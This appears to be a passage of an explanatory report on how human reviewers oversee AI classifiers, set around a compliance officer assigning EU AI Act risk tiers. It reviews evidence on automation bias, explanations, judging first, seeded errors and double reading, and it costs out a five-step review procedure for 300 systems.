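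Elish thinks operators sometimes escape blame. The Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its manufacturer faced many lawsuits, and the press blamed a computer mistake. Investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became widely known, and the technicians had no way of seeing that the machine had malfunctioned. Elish expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. A wrong risk tier is more likely to come to light slowly, which might protect the officer. But the system's description was on her screen, so she would find it harder than the technicians to say that she couldn't have known.

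Elish selected these cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often it happens. Some of the operators also made serious mistakes, and she accepts that automation has made flying much safer. Her argument still points to a weakness in using blame to improve oversight. If the officer can't tell right tiers from wrong ones, a larger penalty for agreeing may only lead the officer to override more of both.

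Taking choices away from reviewers can prevent some mistakes, but it also gives them less influence over the outcome and so less moral responsibility for it. *Don't blame me* (2026) considers a person who has to take over a drone that is about to crash. The designers could make the drone safer by blocking the most dangerous controls, but in the extreme the overseer might then remain only as a scapegoat. VioGén's rule that officers may raise a risk level but never lower it involves the same trade-off.

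### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed tools?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. He argues that they do harm by making faulty tools seem safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, agencies and suppliers can blame the person who was supposed to prevent it.

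One of Green's examples is Eric Loomis, who objected to a Wisconsin court's use of a secret risk score in his sentencing. In 2016, the state's supreme court allowed such scores, provided that judges received written warnings about their limits and did not treat the scores as decisive. Green argues that this lets the judge's discretion excuse the flaws in the score. He also discusses Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a man after facial recognition software matched him to a shoplifter. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work.

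The evidence on people's abilities is less uniform than Green's conclusion suggests. Staff on the Allegheny County hotline followed the tool less often when its score was wrong, and the judge's decisions in Dane County were more accurate than the tool's recommendations. Green's claim about legitimacy is also hard to test, because nobody knows which tools governments would have rejected if they couldn't have promised a human reviewer. Some governments might have used the same tools without one.

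AI tools can make their reviewers worse at catching errors. *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes its author's earlier research, which found that assistance designed to save time, particularly by giving direct answers, was associated with growing reliance. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. A reviewer who passed a test in the first month could therefore fail it a year later.

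Green would shift the burden from the individual to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision, provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get public approval. This would stop agencies from relying on an untested confirm button. But institutions can rubber-stamp too, as New York City officials seem to have done with employers' bias audits. And the officer's company wouldn't need public approval, because it decides for itself whether to buy the classifier and who will use it.

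## Review designs that keep the human judgment independent

The officer's employer decides what she sees on her screen, in what order, and what she must do before closing a file. Researchers have tested several changes to this routine, nearly always on people in other kinds of work. Some changes help, but a popular one, adding an explanation, often makes people more willing to accept wrong advice.

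### Recording a tier before seeing the tool's

A confirm button lets the officer accept a suggested tier without stating her own. Her employer could hide the suggestion until she has recorded her own tier. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this order with a mock court task modelled on RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool. In the task, 150 people read witness statements about three defendants and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. In a separate step, they confirmed or changed a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. That rating was right for the first two defendants and wrong for the last.

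About half of the participants gave their own judgment before seeing the system's rating, and the others did so afterwards. The table shows how many judged the last defendant correctly.

| | Judged first | Saw the wrong rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Answer when confirming or changing the system's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who had not yet seen the wrong rating judged much better. But once they saw it and had to confirm or change it, they lost most of their advantage, and the remaining nine-point gap could be due to chance. In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine clearer cases, three of which had wrong ratings. When they confirmed or changed the system's ratings, 31.3 per cent of those who had judged first gave the right answer on all three wrongly rated cases, compared with 29.5 per cent of the others.

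Only 25 of the 150 people in the first experiment fully accepted the wrong rating. By subtraction, another 67 chose "medium", halfway between what the witnesses indicated and what the software suggested. Similarly, an officer who thinks a system is high-risk but sees the suggestion "minimal" might settle on "limited".

Agudo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Green and Chen in which people who judged both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were the most accurate, so judging first may sometimes improve final answers too. They propose that the person judge first, use the AI as a second opinion, and refer any disagreement to someone else. This fits their results well, because the person's first judgment was the valuable one and lost its value when the same person had to reconcile it with the software's.

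This design takes more time because the officer has to work out every tier herself. Her judgment may also become less independent over the months. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people classify images of fictional tissue samples with help from a simulated AI that consistently got one kind of sample wrong. People with the AI misclassified 32 to 35 per cent of those samples, compared with 4 per cent for people who worked unaided. When the help stopped, the people who had used it still misclassified 15 to 24 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the others. (The lower figure in each range is for people who had been warned about AI errors.) An officer who has used a classifier for a year might therefore repeat its mistakes even when working without it, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that a tier is correct.

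### Making people wait or ask for the answer

Psychologists use "cognitive forcing" for anything that interrupts a quick answer and makes people think. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it by asking people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and choose a substitute. One version made participants answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. Others made them wait for it or click to request it. According to Agudo and colleagues, people who answered first were less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but still followed some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an employer who chose a design based on staff preference might well pick the wrong one.

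Making people work for the answer can also reduce their use of good advice, as it did in Bo and colleagues' bean-counting task.

A 30-second countdown before the confirm button becomes active would add two and a half hours to the review of 300 systems. The officer could spend those seconds reading the file or checking her email. Even if she reads the file, she won't learn from the countdown what counts as profiling.

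### Explanations that persuade

Showing a classifier's written reasons under its suggested tier ought to help the officer spot its mistakes. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested this in real work by having 228 evaluators screen 48 entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social projects. In some cases the evaluators worked alone, in others they saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, and in others they also saw its written reasons.

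Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19 per cent more likely to agree with its recommendation, especially when it recommended rejecting an entry. Written reasons increased agreement further but did not lead to better decisions than the recommendation alone. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), an earlier paper on the experiment, reports that the reasons made no difference on factual criteria but raised agreement by 12 percentage points on criteria that required judgment, among both experts and non-experts. Whether a CV tool performs only a "narrow procedural task" is closer to a question of judgment than to one of fact.

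Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a later version of the paper with a harsher result. Recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons, because reasons led evaluators to make fewer "productive overrides", in which they spotted bad advice and rejected it. The researchers counted rejecting an entry as wrong if a separate expert panel would have advanced it. This standard is reasonable, but it measures agreement with the panel's opinions.

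Experiments in medicine have mostly had similar results. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), participants agreed with wrong predictions 92 per cent of the time when shown which features had influenced the AI, and 77 per cent without an explanation. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a study of skin conditions in which wrong AI advice reduced lay people's accuracy by 21.1 per cent with a written explanation and 14.6 per cent without one. Physicians resisted the wrong explanations better, but an officer without legal training is probably more like the lay people.

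In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure, some with predictions from deliberately biased AI models. The biased predictions alone reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The researchers had hoped that showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had used would expose the bias, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small improvement could be due to chance.

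Explanations seem more useful when people have something to check them against. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Clickable sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. *1 + 1 > 2* (Lu and Zhang), a field experiment at an Asian microloan company, found that loan officers made better decisions when they had both machine explanations and a large amount of information about the applicant.

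A classifier could show the sentence in the system's description that led to the tier and link to the paragraph of the Act it applied. The officer can check both in a minute. If she sees only a fluent summary, she has nothing to check and may find it convincing anyway.

### Evidence without a suggested tier

The tool could go further and suggest no tier. It would list facts for and against each tier, such as "the description mentions ranking applicants", and leave the decision to the officer. Researchers call this approach "evaluative AI". In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), this approach did not improve decisions compared with ordinary AI recommendations or no AI. Participants who received explanations or evidence took longer (about 17 seconds in one comparison). Participants with no AI discussed the features of each case the most, which suggests that a ready-made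 list of evidence may partly replace a person's own search.

One null result can't settle the matter. If the list omits the fact that a system profiles people, the officer may assume there was nothing to find. Similarly, mammography readers missed cancers that the screening software had not marked.

### A written reason for agreeing

Many tools require users to give a reason only when they disagree with the tool. RisCanvi is stricter. According to Agudo and colleagues, a second person must validate an official's decision to change the tool's risk level, but not a decision to confirm it. They cite a study in which officials disagreed with the tool only 3.2 per cent of the time. The extra step may not be the cause, but it can't have encouraged officials to disagree.

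An employer could require reviewers to give a reason whether they confirm or override the classifier. If both take the same effort, effort no longer affects the decision in the previous section's model, and the officer's threshold in the starting example falls from 55 to 50 per cent. This change is small, so most of the benefit would have to come from reviewers thinking through their reasons.

No published trial seems to have tested requiring reviewers to give reasons for agreeing with a classifier. Prescribers who had to give reasons for overriding drug alerts often picked whatever the menu offered, which is discouraging. A better form would drop the menu and ask the officer to copy the fact that decided the tier and name the provision it triggers. At five minutes a file, 300 systems would take 25 hours. The officer could still copy the fact and the provision from the classifier's explanation,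 so she should write her reason before she sees that explanation.

### Seeded errors and the airport precedent

Airport security has used seeded errors for decades. In threat image projection, X-ray machines at many airports insert pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the images of real bags. After the screener flags the bag or lets it pass, the machine reveals that the picture was a test. Screeners rarely see a real bomb and, like the officer, don't get feedback from the job itself. The test pictures give them both practice and feedback.

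The seeded cases need careful design. An experiment on AI reviewers, also titled *Beyond accuracy*, used recommendations that broke exactly one of the user's requirements and always showed the evidence of the fault, so lack of information could not explain a missed error. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of trauma care, placed its wrong recommendations in borderline cases to make the mistakes look realistic. The researchers made three of every twelve recommendations wrong, hoping this would be enough to measure overreliance without destroying trust in the system.

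Seeded errors in risk tiers should be clear to anyone who checks, because lawyers may disagree about borderline tiers. The catch rate will therefore overstate the share of real errors the officer catches, because some of those are harder to spot. It will also be imprecise, since an officer who catches 10 of 20 seeded errors could have a true rate anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. An employer could pool results over several years or officers, but should be slow to punish anyone for a bad month.

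Someone must also remove the seeded files before they enter the company's records. On a compliance platform that copies answers between questionnaires, one seeded file left behind could support several false claims.

Seeded errors work well for measuring how well people review, as Anthropic's test of approval prompts showed. It is less certain that they also make people more careful. Baggage screeners, for example, may learn to recognise inserted pictures of weapons without getting better at finding real ones.

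### Checking agreements again, and limiting the caseload

Seeded errors reveal only the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant. A second person can find other kinds by classifying a random sample of confirmed files without seeing the tier assigned by the tool or the officer. New York's State Comptroller did something similar with the city's reviews of bias audits.

Small samples give limited reassurance. If a company re-examines 30 of 178 confirmed files and finds no errors, about 15 of the 178 could still have the wrong tier. Any errors it does find are useful beyond the individual corrections because they may share a cause. Gaube and colleagues use the term "systemic oversight" for looking for patterns across many decisions and then changing the tool or the task.

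An employer can also limit how many files an officer reviews in a day. Studies of such limits are hard to find, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts in a session, but clinicians with more patients did not accept fewer reminders. A daily limit therefore seems more useful than a yearly one. At six files a day, an officer would need 50 working days to review 300 systems.

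### One reader or two

Sweden's MASAI trial compared standard reading by two radiologists with AI-supported screening that assigned readers according to risk. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, two read those scored 10, and the readers could see the software's findings.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds was 0.88 times as high with AI as without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, which narrowly ruled out the increase of more than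 20 per cent that the researchers had set out to exclude.

This design has the best evidence of any discussed here, but the trial can't separate the benefit of the division of labour from that of the software's marks. The radiologists' judgments also weren't independent of the software.

In ScreenTrustCAD, another screening study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The AI acted as a third reader, and if its score passed a set threshold, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement performed better than conventional reading and is close to what Agudo and colleagues recommend.

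The MASAI trial had at least one radiologist read every mammogram, which was probably wise. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that, in Norwegian screening data, the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected. A programme that let the software clear all lower-scoring mammograms without a radiologist would have missed the other 12.9 per cent. With a newer version, it would have missed 6.5 per cent.

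Classifiers for AI systems have no comparable score that anyone has tested against later outcomes. A company that wants to divide its files should therefore use facts about each system, such as whether it affects people's jobs, rather than the classifier's confidence.

### Rating the evidence

| Design | Main cost | Evidence that it improves review |
|---|---|---|
| Own tier first | A full reading of every file | Moderate for the first judgment, mixed for the final answer |
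| Forced pause | Little time, some irritation | Moderate, from simple tasks |
| Written explanation | Almost none | Mostly unfavourable; better with sources to check |
| Evidence without a tier | The officer does the classifying | Weak, with one null result |
| Reason for agreeing | Minutes per file | Untested |
| Seeded errors | Writing and removing test files | Strong as a measurement, uncertain as a remedy |
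| Re-review of agreements | A second skilled reader | Good for finding errors, untested as a remedy |
| Caseload limit | Slower work or more staff | Indirect and mixed |
| Two readers for risky cases | A second reader for some files | Strong in mammography, untested for AI risk tiers |

### A procedure for 300 systems

Suppose the officer's company has 300 AI systems to classify. If they resemble the 106 systems in the appliedAI study, 54 are clearly high-risk, 126 clearly low-risk and 120 unclear. The company could combine the better-supported designs as follows.

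1. The team that uses a system fills in a fact sheet. The officer asks at least one actual user what the system does now, since that could reveal that a chatbot has started interviewing applicants.
2. She records a tier and the fact that decided it, without seeing the classifier's answer. She does at most six files a day.
3. Software compares the two tiers. If they match, the file closes, with one exception. When both are "limited" or "minimal" but the system is used in a sensitive field such as employment, credit or product safety, a legally trained second reader classifies it without seeing either tier.
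4. A lawyer settles every disagreement. The lawyer sees the reasons for each tier, but not which came from the classifier.
5. Over the year, the company adds 20 seeded files and has someone re-examine 30 of the closed ones.

The second reader checks only low tiers because nobody else in the company is likely to question them.

Suppose the classifier assigns the wrong tier to 30 systems. The officer independently finds the right tier for 15 of these and makes the same mistake as the classifier on the other 15. She also errs on 27 of the 270 systems that the classifier gets right, so she and the classifier disagree on 42 systems. Suppose also that the second reader receives 80 files, including 10 of the 15 shared mistakes, and catches 6 of those 10 but disputes 4 correct tiers.

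The lawyer now has 52 disputes to decide, 21 over real classifier errors and 31 over false alarms. If the lawyer decides nine in ten correctly, they will miss about 2 of the real errors and change about 3 correct tiers to wrong ones. With the 9 shared mistakes that nobody caught, that makes about 14 wrong tiers, fewer than half of the original 30.

The officer would need 225 hours at 45 minutes a file, the second reader 80 and the lawyer 52. Re-examining 30 files would take another 30 hours, and writing and reviewing the seeded files about 35. The total is roughly 420 hours, or a quarter of one person's working year. All these inputs are guesses, but the company could replace most with measured figures after the first hundred files.

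### Would automation with audits do better?

A company might object that it could drop routine human review, let the classifier decide, and pay a lawyer to audit a sample. The evidence partly supports this objection. In the glaucoma study, people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone, and nine in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the software when they overrode it.

The table compares the options for the same 300 systems. The confirm-button row uses the officer's earlier catch rate of 20 per cent and false override rate of 1 per cent, at ten minutes a file. The audit row assumes that a lawyer spends an hour on each of 60 randomly chosen files, corrects 5 of the 6 errors in them and makes one new mistake.

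| | Wrong tiers left | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 30 | 0 |
| Confirm button | 27 | 50 |
| Classifier with an audit of 60 files | 26 | 60 |
| The five-step procedure | 14 | 420 |

The audit does about as well as the confirm button for similar effort, and it also shows the company how often the classifier is wrong. If one badly worded question about profiling caused half of the 30 errors, the audit would probably find about three of them. The company could then correct the question, reclassify all 300 systems and perhaps remove 15 errors at once, whereas an officer who overrides one tier corrects only that file.

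The five-step procedure takes about 26 hours for each error it removes, compared with 15 for the confirm button and the audit. That may be too long to spend on a mislabelled spam filter. It is easier to justify for recruitment software that could reject thousands of applicants, or for a banned system, which already exposes the company to fines. A random audit of 60 files has a one-in-five chance of including any particular system, so it would probably miss the one that matters most. Rereading the fact sheet during an audit also can't reveal that the sheet is out of date.

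The company could reasonably use the full procedure for the first year, when disagreements with the classifier would reveal its recurring faults. After that, it could let the corrected classifier assign the tier for the 126 plainly low-risk systems and have someone audit a sample by talking to the people who use them. This would save the officer about 95 hours a year if she would otherwise review every system annually. She could spend those hours on the 120 unclear systems, where her own judgment is most likely to change the tier.
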